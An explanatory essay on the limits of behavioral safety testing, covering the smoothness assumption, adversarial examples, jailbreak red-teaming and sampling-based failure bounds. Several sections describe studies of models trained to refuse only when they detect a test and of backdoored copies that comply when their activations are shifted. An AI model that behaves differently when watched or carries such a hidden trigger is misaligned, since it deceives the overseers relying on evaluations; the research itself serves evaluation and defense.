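# Adversarial Examples, Jailbreaks and the Smoothness Assumption in Behavioral Safety Evaluation

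## What a behavioral test assumes about inputs it did not include

A behavioral safety evaluation judges whether an AI model is safe by running it on chosen inputs and grading the outputs, without examining the model's internals. Developers use these evaluations to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Suppose a developer sends a language model 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses all of them, and the developer concludes that it will refuse other requests like these. That conclusion covers vastly more inputs than the 1,000 tested, and it does not follow from the results by logic alone. It usually depends on an unstated assumption, called the smoothness assumption, that a model behaves similarly on inputs that are close to one another. This assumption can fail. A barely visible change to a photograph can make an image classifier mislabel it, and rewording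 a request can make a language model comply with what it had refused.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test includes only some of those questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Generalizing beyond the tested questions relies on what Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call "situation-generalization", the assumption that one can extend a model's observed behavior, with enough confidence, to the relevant real-world situations. They mainly criticize tests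 that ask a model how it would act in a described scenario, but they think most benchmarks face the same issue.

Everyday talk about safety tends to hide the step from tested inputs to untested ones. Anthropic's guide for evaluators, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built.

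### Terms

Behavioral evaluation means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, for example by having it translate 200 sentences and grading the translations. Such a test can measure a capability, which is what the model can do, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do. Refusal is a propensity, since a model may be able to do what it refuses to do.

A neighborhood is the set of inputs that count as close to a tested input under a stated measure of distance. For the question "What is the capital of France?", one possible neighborhood is every sentence that differs from it by one word. This includes "What was the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Finland?", which has a different correct answer. It excludes "Which city is France's seat of government?", which means nearly the same as the original.

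An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by deliberate search, so that a model gets it wrong. A search program might adjust pixel brightness in a photograph of a cat until a classifier labels it a toaster, while a person still sees the same cat.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. If a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal how a novel ends, any prompt that makes it reveal the ending is a jailbreak, however long or odd. So a jailbreak doesn't have to be close to any input the bookshop tested.

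Prompt sensitivity means that a model's answers or scores change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning, and it can occur without an adversary. For example, a model might get an arithmetic question right when the answer options are labeled with letters but wrong when they are labeled with numbers.

### Smoothness as a condition on probabilities

Stating the assumption exactly requires defining "behavior." *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, which is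 the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behavior in question.

Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of a prompt x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two prompts, say the number of words one must change, add or delete to turn x into x′. The smoothness assumption then becomes what mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. For some constant K, and for all prompts x and x′,

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′).

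Under the smoothness assumption, the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. With K = 0.001, changing ten words can raise the chance of a harmful answer by at most one percentage point. Smoothness would therefore extend test results to untested requests. If every tested request has at most a probability q of eliciting a harmful answer, and every request the developer cares about is within r changed words of a tested one, then the probability for each of those requests is at most q + K·r.

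The smoothness condition is useful only if K, the most that a one-word edit can change the elicitation probability, is small. Every model satisfies the condition with K = 1, because probabilities run from 0 to 1 and the smallest possible edit is one word, so K = 1 rules nothing out. Tests cannot establish that K is small. If two prompts one word apart have elicitation probabilities that differ by 0.1, then K is at least 0.1, but an untested pair could always differ by more.

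There is some evidence that K is uncomfortably large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the probability that each wording, including the original, would elicit a harmful answer. Some rewordings changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability was roughly one in a million on the original wording and 0.19 on the worst rewording. Both sentences are under ten words long, so K is at least 0.02, and at that value a ten-word change could take a request from certain refusal to a harmful answer one time in five. The worst of 25 rewordings is not typical, but a safety claim about "requests like these" has to cover it too.

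Even when the probabilities change gradually, the model can switch abruptly between refusing and complying. Many evaluators use greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. Suppose the first token of a refusal has probability 0.51 and the first token of a compliant answer has probability 0.49. Moving just over one percentage point from the first to the second reverses their order. The model then continues from the compliant opening, so the evaluator sees a compliant answer instead of a refusal.

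Some jumps of this kind are unavoidable. If we turn a request that a model refuses into one that it answers, changing one word at a time, and each decision is a plain yes or no, then at some step a single word flips the decision. Often it should. "How do I open my car without the key?" and "How do I open his car without the key?" may deserve different replies. A refusal rule that was smooth everywhere, in the sense that no one-word change flipped its decision, would have to refuse everything or nothing. The smoothness assumption is reasonable only for changes that don't change the right answer.

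Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measures the stability of a model's probabilities and decisions separately. The score for probabilities uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare the model's output distributions before and after a small change to the input. The score for a yes-or-no decision is the expected probability that the decision survives such a change. This decision score is an average, so it is weaker than a Lipschitz condition. A score of 0.999 is possible even if one small change in a thousand always flips the decision.

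A model refuses a given request with some probability, and one answer per prompt is too few to estimate it. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, that error alone would mark about 63% of requests. If the error rate were that high and equal across models, Olmo's share would also have been at least about 63%, so judge error probably does not explain most of the Llama result.

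### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A developer cannot infer a model's behavior on untested inputs from test results alone, without further assumptions. A counting argument from learning theory, one of a family known as no-free-lunch theorems, shows why. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple version. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and someone has observed the output on m of the inputs. Then exactly k^(n−m) functions fit all the observations. For any unobserved input and any possible output, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output, so every output has an equal share, 1/k.

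A toy case makes this concrete. Describe requests by three yes-or-no features, for instance whether the request is long, whether it is polite and whether it is in English. That makes eight possible kinds of request. A developer tests six kinds and the model refuses all six. Two kinds, call them G and H, remain untested, and four complete patterns of behavior fit the record:

| Pattern | Six tested kinds | G | H |
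|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuses all | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | refuses all | refuses | complies |
| 3 | refuses all | complies | refuses |
| 4 | refuses all | complies | complies |

Suppose a model can either refuse or comply with each of eight requests, A through H, and it refused the six that were tested, A through F. Four patterns of behavior remain possible for G and H. The model refuses G in two of them and complies in the other two, and the same is true of H. This is the same even split as before the tests. The result also holds for larger sets of requests. With a million possible requests and 1,000 recorded refusals, 2^999,000 patterns remain, and the model complies with any given untested request in exactly half of them.

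Even if earlier models that passed such tests also behaved well afterwards, their success cannot by itself justify expecting later models to do the same. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when each past learning problem is treated as an observation, because the record of past problems is compatible with equally many continuations of every kind.

This should worry an evaluator less than it may seem, because the count weights every pattern equally, which is itself a strong assumption. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work through a similar case with eight kinds of oatmeal. They argue that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next example is still fifty-fifty however many one has seen, and they find no good reason to grant this. A more modest result still holds: for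 any rule that goes from data alone to predictions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Every such rule has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, gives a compatible account in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), in which how well a learning method generalizes depends on how well it is aligned with the real world.

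Equal weighting describes a trained language model poorly because it treats the response to each prompt as independent of the others. One set of parameters produces all the responses, and training that changes the response to one request changes the responses to many others. So the counting argument shows that a developer who generalizes from 1,000 refusals relies on some assumption, but not that every such assumption is unjustified. It also cannot identify the right assumption, because that depends on facts about how models behave.

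### Four kinds of claim

How strong an assumption the developer needs depends on what "it will refuse others like them" means. The phrase has at least four readings, and people easily shift from one to another.

| Kind of claim | Applied to the refusing model | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | No change of up to three words to any of the 1,000 requests gets a harmful answer | One such change that does |
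| Average-case | Of the harmful requests users send, fewer than 0.3% get a harmful answer | A higher rate among those requests |
| Tail | Among the next million such requests, even the most failure-prone has an elicitation probability below 5% | One request among them with a higher probability |
| Budget-limited | Forty hours of expert searching found no prompt that gets a harmful answer | An error in the record of the search |

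Testing alone cannot establish a worst-case claim, because the neighborhood of a tested input is too large to check. A 20-word prompt in which each word has ten acceptable substitutes has more than 10^20 variants. A single bad variant would refute the claim, but random testing would almost certainly miss it. A small enough K would support a worst-case claim, but as noted above, tests cannot show that K is small.

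Two models can have the same average failure rate on the same requests but differ in the tail, the few requests most likely to elicit a harmful answer. Suppose one model has an elicitation probability of 0.1% on every harmful request, while another always complies with one request in 1,000 and always refuses the rest. Both fail 1,000 times in a million uses, on average. A user who wants a harmful answer from the first model must keep trying, while a user who finds the right request for the second gets the answer every time. Methods exist for forecasting the tail from a small test, but they start from elicitation probabilities rather than a count of refusals.

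Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a good example of a budget-limited claim. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the model's safeguards on computer-attack tasks. It obtained no working attack from the model alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works across many kinds of harmful request. It did report 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's review attributed one to permitted work and the other ten to material that its policy also allows, though in four of those ten the testers reached a working attack with the help of a second, weaker model. So "no jailbreak found" depends on both the hours spent and what the parties agreed to count. Another 74 hours of testing, or a more skilled team, might find a jailbreak without making the original statement false.

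The same document includes an average-case result that points the other way, though the two findings are compatible. Without the production safeguards, the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Some public rankings now make a similar distinction. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a separate test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

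### What sampling gives without smoothness

An average-case claim doesn't need the smoothness assumption if the developer samples the test requests at random. Suppose she draws 1,000 requests independently from a stated distribution, such as all the harmful requests that users sent last month, and samples one answer to each. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. This chance is 37% at a failure rate of 0.1%, just under 5% at 0.3%, and about one in 23,000 at 1%. If she sees no failures, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.3%. For other sample sizes with no failures, the 95% bound is approximately three divided by the number of requests.

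Nazeri and colleagues apply the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. Their formula splits the allowed error between an upper and a lower bound, so for 1,000 answers with no failures it gives a slightly higher upper bound of 0.37%.

The bound holds however irregular the model is, which is consistent with the counting argument. In nearly all the patterns that the no-free-lunch theorem counts, the model complies with about half of all requests, so it would almost certainly comply with at least one of 1,000 randomly drawn requests. Random selection makes the smoothness assumption unnecessary, but the developer learns only about the rate across the whole distribution and cannot certify any particular untested request.

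An upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million draws without a failure. Even at that rate, Angell and colleagues point out, a service with a million queries a day would produce one harmful output a day on average.

The bound depends on the requests being independent as much as on their number. If the 1,000 requests were really 40 requests in 25 rewordings each, and rewordings of the same request always produced the same result, the developer would have only 40 independent draws and the bound would rise to about 7%. Dividing three by Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests would be invalid for the same reason, because its testers chose each request based on earlier results, in order to make the model fail.

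The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the test and answered under the same settings, and real use may differ in both. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in real use. The gap could as easily run in the other direction for another model or task, and drawing more samples from the evaluation would not reveal it.

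The distribution of requests can also change after the test. Suppose one prompt reliably makes the model fail and accounts for one in ten million user requests. A sample of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, and the 0.3% bound will be correct. If someone then publishes the prompt and its share grows to one in a hundred, the failure rate will rise to at least 1% even though the model has not changed.

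## The view that tests alone say nothing about untested inputs

The most skeptical view of behavioral evaluation is that test results, taken alone, support no conclusion about any input outside the test. Skeptics accept that evaluators often predict untested behavior correctly, but think these predictions rest on assumptions that the tests never checked. The no-free-lunch argument supports this view only in the abstract, so skeptics need evidence about real networks. The best-known evidence comes from image classifiers.

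### Image changes too small to notice

Researchers had expected a neural network to label an image correctly if the image was close enough to one it already labeled correctly, since a tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that for deep networks "the smoothness assumption that underlies many kernel methods does not hold." Kernel methods are learning algorithms that label a new input by its similarity to the training examples, which works only if similar inputs usually share a label.

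To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network f assign that label:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here m is the number of pixel values, ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they instead minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, which is high when the network gives that label a low probability. They varied the weight to find a small change that produced the label. This method can miss the smallest change, so the nearest error may be closer than they report.

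They found an adversarial example close to every image they tried, on every network they studied. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One classifier of handwritten digits, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, labeled all its training images correctly. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 raised its error on those images to 100%. On the same measure, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. An evaluator who tested the network with random noise of 0.1 would have judged it stable under changes nearly twice as large as the adversarial ones that made it mislabel every image.

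Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable yet lie near virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie near every point on a line. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur, and the noise comparison has a simpler geometric explanation.

They also calculated an upper limit on K, the constant in the smoothness condition, from the network's weights instead of its behavior. They limited how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiplied these limits to get one for the whole network. AlexNet's eight layers had limits between 2.75 and 11, which multiply to roughly 790,000. A small enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large leaves open whether they exist.

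### Whether the failures belong to one network

One could dismiss adversarial examples as accidents of training if each network failed on its own arbitrary set of images. Szegedy and colleagues therefore measured transfer, or how well an attack found on one model works on another. They fed the adversarial examples made for the 100-unit digit classifier to five other classifiers. The linear ones among them have no hidden layers and differ in how heavily training penalized large weights.

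| Classifier | Error on original images | Error with random noise of 0.1 | Error on adversarial examples made for the 100-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-unit network itself | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 6.6% |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.57% | 0.8% | 2% |
| Linear, light penalty | 6.7% | 5.0% | 28.9% |
| Linear, medium penalty | 10% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 21.2% | 18.3% | 21.1% |

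Transfer was less broad than the last column alone suggests. The heavily penalized linear classifier got 21.1% of the adversarial examples wrong, but also 21.2% of the original images, so there is no sign of transfer to it. Transfer to the lightly penalized one was substantial. Examples made for the heavily penalized classifier transferred much better, causing between 34% and 76% error on the other five, but the changes to the images were more than twice as large, at 0.14.

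In a second experiment, the researchers trained two networks of the same design, each on a different half of the 60,000 training digits. Adversarial examples made for the first network caused 5.9% error on the second, compared with 2.1% on unmodified test images. When the researchers enlarged the same changes to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%. Examples made for the second network caused 8.2% error on the first, and 27% when enlarged. The two networks shared no training images but were partly vulnerable to the same changes, so the vulnerability is not just an accident of one training run.

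### Two networks that no training example can tell apart

A theorem supports the skeptic from another side. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that two networks can agree on every training example throughout training and still change by different amounts on an input outside the training set. Write F(w, z) for the first network's output on input z when its weights are w. The second network is

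F̃(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z) · φ(w).

The function ψ is a localized bump that is zero and flat at every training input but not at some chosen input z\* outside the training set. The function φ depends only on the weights, and its value differs between the start and end of training.

The added term is zero at the training inputs whatever the weights are, so the two networks give the same outputs there, and a small change to any weight affects those outputs equally in both. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, uses only this information, so it takes both networks through the same sequence of weights. At z\*, however, the second network's output changes by an additional ψ(z\*) times the change in φ.

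Two networks, each with a single weight w, show how this works. The first outputs w for every input z, and the second outputs w + w · sin²(πz). The sine term is zero and flat at every whole number. If all the training inputs are whole numbers and training moves w from 0 to 1, both networks end up outputting 1 on every training example. But at z = 2.5, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 2.

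The construction would also work with an evaluator's test inputs, since one can choose a bump that is zero at those too. More tests leave less room for the networks to disagree but don't eliminate it. Both networks in the theorem are infinitely differentiable, which is what mathematicians usually mean by "smooth," so the evaluator needs a limit on how sharply the output can vary between the tested points, not just a guarantee that it has no jumps or corners.

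Litman and Guo also calculate how much such a limit would help. Suppose inputs vary in d independent ways and the network has m well-behaved derivatives, with m greater than d/2. Training on n examples then leaves part of the network's change on new inputs undetermined, and the bound on that part is proportional to n^−(m/d − 1/2). With d = 2 and m = 4, using 100 times as many examples makes the bound 1,000 times smaller. With d = 100 and m = 60, the same increase shrinks it by only about 37%. Text and photographs probably resemble the second case, so even a justified smoothness assumption may give weak guarantees about them.

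### A look-up table and a model that recognizes tests

Two imaginary models illustrate a similar point without mathematics. The first is a look-up table that contains only the right answers to the questions in a test of, say, dangerous biological knowledge. It gets a perfect score, so an evaluator would conclude that it has the capability, but it cannot answer any other question.

The second model detects whether an input belongs to the test. It sends test inputs to a component that gives ignorant answers and all other inputs to a fully capable one. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model lacks the capability being tested.

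Nobody thinks current models work in either of these ways, but the skeptic asks how anyone knows this. As with the counting argument, the good record of earlier models does not settle the question, because that record is itself only a set of test results.

Evaluators could expose the look-up table in the first example by using questions written after the developer finished the model, because the table has to contain the questions in advance. This wouldn't work against the second model if it detects tests by their style, because it would send new questions in the same style to the same component.

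### A model trained to switch under test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a simple version of the model that recognizes tests. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on about 1,500 examples. Each prompt appeared both with a preamble indicating an evaluation and with one indicating real use. He trained the model to output only a label, REFUSE for evaluation and COMPLY for real use, so the experiment involved no harmful content. On new prompts with the original preambles, the model chose the right label every time.

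Santos-Grueiro then reworded the preambles while keeping their meaning, and the switch mostly failed. The model gave the intended label in 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%.

| Meaning of the reworded preamble | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The 458 correct refusals behind the 15.9% figure are no evidence that the model recognized a reworded evaluation signal. In two thirds of cases the model gave neither label, perhaps because the reworded preambles no longer specified the form of the answer. When it did give a label, it chose REFUSE 959 times out of 960, about as often for real use as for evaluation. It seems to have defaulted to that label, possibly because the training data contained, by design, more evaluation examples than real-use examples.

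Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop from 100% to 15.9% as further evidence that a model's behavior under a standard test does little to predict its behavior on similar inputs. The drop partly supports this, since a perfect score with one preamble did not predict the result with a paraphrase of it. But it does not show a hidden tendency to comply that appears outside the test, because the model gave the COMPLY label once in 1,440 cases under the reworded signals for real use.

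It also doesn't show that paraphrasing would defeat every switch of this kind. This model was small and learned only one wording of each signal. Training on many wordings might produce a switch that responds to the meaning. Even if a switch does depend on exact words, an evaluator who doesn't know them is unlikely to try them.

A common reply to the skeptic is that training favors simple patterns, and "refuse only when tested" is more complicated than "refuse." Santos-Grueiro answers that, in the experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset produced the conditional behavior. But the dataset explicitly taught that behavior by pairing the same prompts with opposite labels. The result shows that a developer or a saboteur could easily train a model to refuse only when tested, but it doesn't show how often this behavior would arise when nobody intended it.

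### Models that refuse alike but differ inside

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models whose differences appear only when someone alters their internal states. They started with three small open-weight models that usually refuse harmful requests. They trained a copy of each to keep refusing in ordinary use but comply when the researchers added a small, fixed change to its activations (the numbers a network computes while producing its output) at one middle layer.

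On direct harmful requests, the altered copies looked at least as safe as the originals. The original Qwen 2.5 model gave harmful answers to 13% of the requests and its altered copy to 5%. The rates for the other two pairs were between 0% and 2%. Results with fixed jailbreak prompts were inconsistent. The altered Llama copy was easier to jailbreak than its original, while the altered Gemma copy was harder.

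Intervening on the models clearly distinguished the altered copies from the originals. The researchers searched for small changes to the activations that would produce harmful answers, without using the change from training to guide the search. The search succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts for the altered copies and 3% to 48% for the originals, while random changes of matched size succeeded on at most 12%. When trained further on harmful examples, the altered copies reached 80% harmful compliance within five steps, while the originals took 10 to 25.

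How much this finding helps the skeptic depends on what access people have to the model. A chat user cannot edit activations, so a weakness to such edits does not necessarily mean a weakness on some untested prompt. The finding applies directly to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can edit them freely. One result from Jiang and colleagues links the internal weakness to inputs. On the Llama pair, an automated search for text to append to a request succeeded on 52% of 25 harmful behaviors for the altered copy and 16% for the original. The result covers a single pair of models and a small sample, but it suggests that a hard enough search over inputs can sometimes detect a difference that a fixed list of prompts misses.

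Jiang and colleagues call their construction an existence proof and do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. They also applied their interventions to five released models, four of them safety-trained. None of the four showed a large weakness of this kind, though one, Qwen2.5-7B, complied on 16 of 60 prompts after a push in the harmful direction and on 8 of 60 after a random push. Four models are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

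### What the skeptical argument refutes

The argument defeats worst-case claims that rest on samples alone. The digit classifier withstood random noise but failed on every image under smaller, deliberately chosen changes, so no number of successful noise tests could have shown that the neighborhoods of those images were free of errors. The bump construction shows why this is a problem in principle as well as in practice.

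It is much weaker against other claims. Szegedy and colleagues refuted the assumption that changes small enough to be hard to see never alter the label. Their noise results are consistent with the claim that random changes of that size rarely alter it. The network trained on half of the digits had 2% error on unmodified test images and 2.6% with noise of 0.1. An average-case claim about random noise would have been correct for this network, even though the worst-case claim was false.

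Adversarial examples also transfer between networks. Examples made for one network raised the error of another from 2.1% to 43%, which would not happen if a network's errors away from its tested inputs were arbitrary. The failures have some structure, so an evaluator can learn about one model's weaknesses by studying another.

Claims about average behavior face a different difficulty, which is that the inputs in real use may not resemble the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on it. Suppose a safe and an unsafe model behave identically except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test distribution and a larger share δ of real use. An evaluator tests one of the two models, each equally likely, on m randomly drawn inputs. Then any estimate of the risk in real use is wrong on average by at least

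(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m,

where L is the difference in expected harm between trigger and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If triggers are one in 10,000 test inputs and half of all real inputs, and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests the average error is still at least 11 percentage points. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests rarely included snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows constantly.

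Nearly all of that error comes from the gap between ε and δ. Srivastava's second theorem covers evaluators who choose each input in light of earlier results. In this theorem, the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. Real use then reaches them about as rarely as testing does, so these failures are hard to find but also do little harm on average. With the same ε, L and number of tests, the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points. To get a large error against such an evaluator, Srivastava has to assume that the deployment environment contains information the evaluator lacks, such as a secret trigger.

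A simulation by Santos-Grueiro shows the same dependence on the test conditions. Agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always marked the safe bridge in testing, but were present only half the time in deployment. One agent avoided lava regardless of the guardrails, while another took a risky shortcut whenever there were few of them. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%. More test runs with guardrails would not have distinguished the agents, but a few dozen without guardrails would have.

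This suggests an assumption that evaluators can partly check. Santos-Grueiro proves that the probability of any behavior can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested or used. If I is 0.005 (in natural-log units), the probabilities differ by at most ten percentage points. Making tests hard to tell from real use therefore limits how much the model's overall behavior can change, without assuming smoothness. The limit applies only to overall rates, and I is difficult to estimate for a capable model.

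Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need to look inside models as well. *When can we trust model evaluations?* takes a similar position on alignment (whether a model has the intended aims), but says behavioral tests should be adequate for measuring capabilities. The distinction is reasonable, because solving hard new problems shows that a model can solve them, whereas refusing requests in a test doesn't show that it would refuse them under other conditions. However, a low capability score is less informative than a high one, as the second imaginary model illustrates.

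Examining a model's internals still requires assumptions. Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, and it gave the altered copies almost the same scores as the originals. Their interventions did better but also covered a finite number of prompts, layers and directions. A skeptic who rejects every inference from tested to untested cases would also have to reject using these findings to predict new cases.

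It is more useful to ask developers to state which assumption they are relying on. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls for developers to explicitly state and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The developer with 1,000 refusals would have to say whether the conclusion depends on random sampling, on tests that resemble real use, or on similar requests getting similar answers, and give evidence for that assumption.

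## The view that adversarial failures follow from ordinary error rates

The digit classifier in the 2013 experiments withstood random noise but mislabeled every image after smaller, deliberately chosen changes. A second view explains this contrast by the ordinary geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that if a classifier mislabels even a small share of noisy copies of an image, we should expect an error very close to the image itself, because the space has thousands of dimensions. On this view, adversarial examples follow from an error rate that an evaluator can measure by random sampling, and they are no reason to distrust that measurement.

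### From an error rate to a distance

An image with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional space. n is 3,072 for the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. Gaussian noise of size σ shifts each pixel value by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Ford and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, so they count an error whenever the classifier gives a noisy copy any other label.

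The argument starts with a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary between two labels. For a correctly labeled image, the errors are all the points on the far side of that boundary, a region called a half-space. Let d be the distance from the image to the boundary, and u the direction of the shortest path there. Noise z carries the image across the boundary exactly when it moves it at least d in direction u. Movement perpendicular to u has no effect because it runs parallel to the boundary.

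The movement in direction u is a weighted sum of the independent pixel changes, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. Such a sum again follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is therefore the chance that a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ exceeds d:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With μ = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away.

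Whether 0.23 is close depends on the number of dimensions, because the total length of the noise is about σ√n. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy lies about 0.17 from the original, so the nearest error is farther away than most noisy copies. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, and the nearest error is 24 times closer than that. Nearly all of that 5.54 comes from movement parallel to the boundary.

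| Error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error | How many times longer typical noise is (3,072 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 18 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 12 |

The same arithmetic explains the 2013 noise comparison. Those digit images have 784 pixels, so an adversarial change averaging 0.058 per pixel has a total length of about 1.6. If the entire change is directed toward the boundary, it moves the image 16 times as far in that direction as noise of 0.1 per pixel typically does.

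If the boundary is flat, random tests can support a worst-case claim, but only over a short distance. An evaluator who sees no errors in 1,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1 can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%, and so that no error lies within 0.27 of the image. Three million copies without an error would extend that distance only to 0.48. Randomized smoothing, a method for building stability into a classifier, uses a related calculation.

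Accuracy on clean images cannot replace the error rate under noise in this calculation. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) describe images that each contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by only adding up pixel brightness. But if the images have 25 pixels and the brightness shift is 0.01 per pixel, the nearest error is 0.05 away. By the formula, noise of 0.1 would make this classifier wrong 31% of the time.

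### How flat the boundaries of real networks are

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula is only approximate for them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how curved a boundary can be before the argument fails. If the boundary is flat enough, the distance to an error in a random direction is about √n times the distance to the nearest error. For the ImageNet photographs they used, √n is roughly 400, which is why a person can easily see the random noise needed to fool a network but not the adversarial change.

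They also studied an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen dimensions. The smallest successful change is then about √(n/m) times the smallest that an unrestricted attacker needs. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only ten times as large, which may still be invisible in a complex photograph. Low error under random noise thus gives little protection against an attacker who can control even a small random subset of the dimensions.

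On four networks, with m between a hundredth and a quarter of n, the measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. The theorem behind the prediction assumes that the boundary is very flat. When m is a hundredth of n, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the nearest error. For a single random direction in an ImageNet photograph, it must be at least 750,000 times that distance. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure curvature in the full space, so they relied on two-dimensional slices, in which the boundary looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different labels met.

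Ford and colleagues tested the formula with fully random noise. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. They did this for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and compared medians over groups of 50 images. Most groups fell close to the line for a flat boundary. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. As in the 2013 experiments, the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

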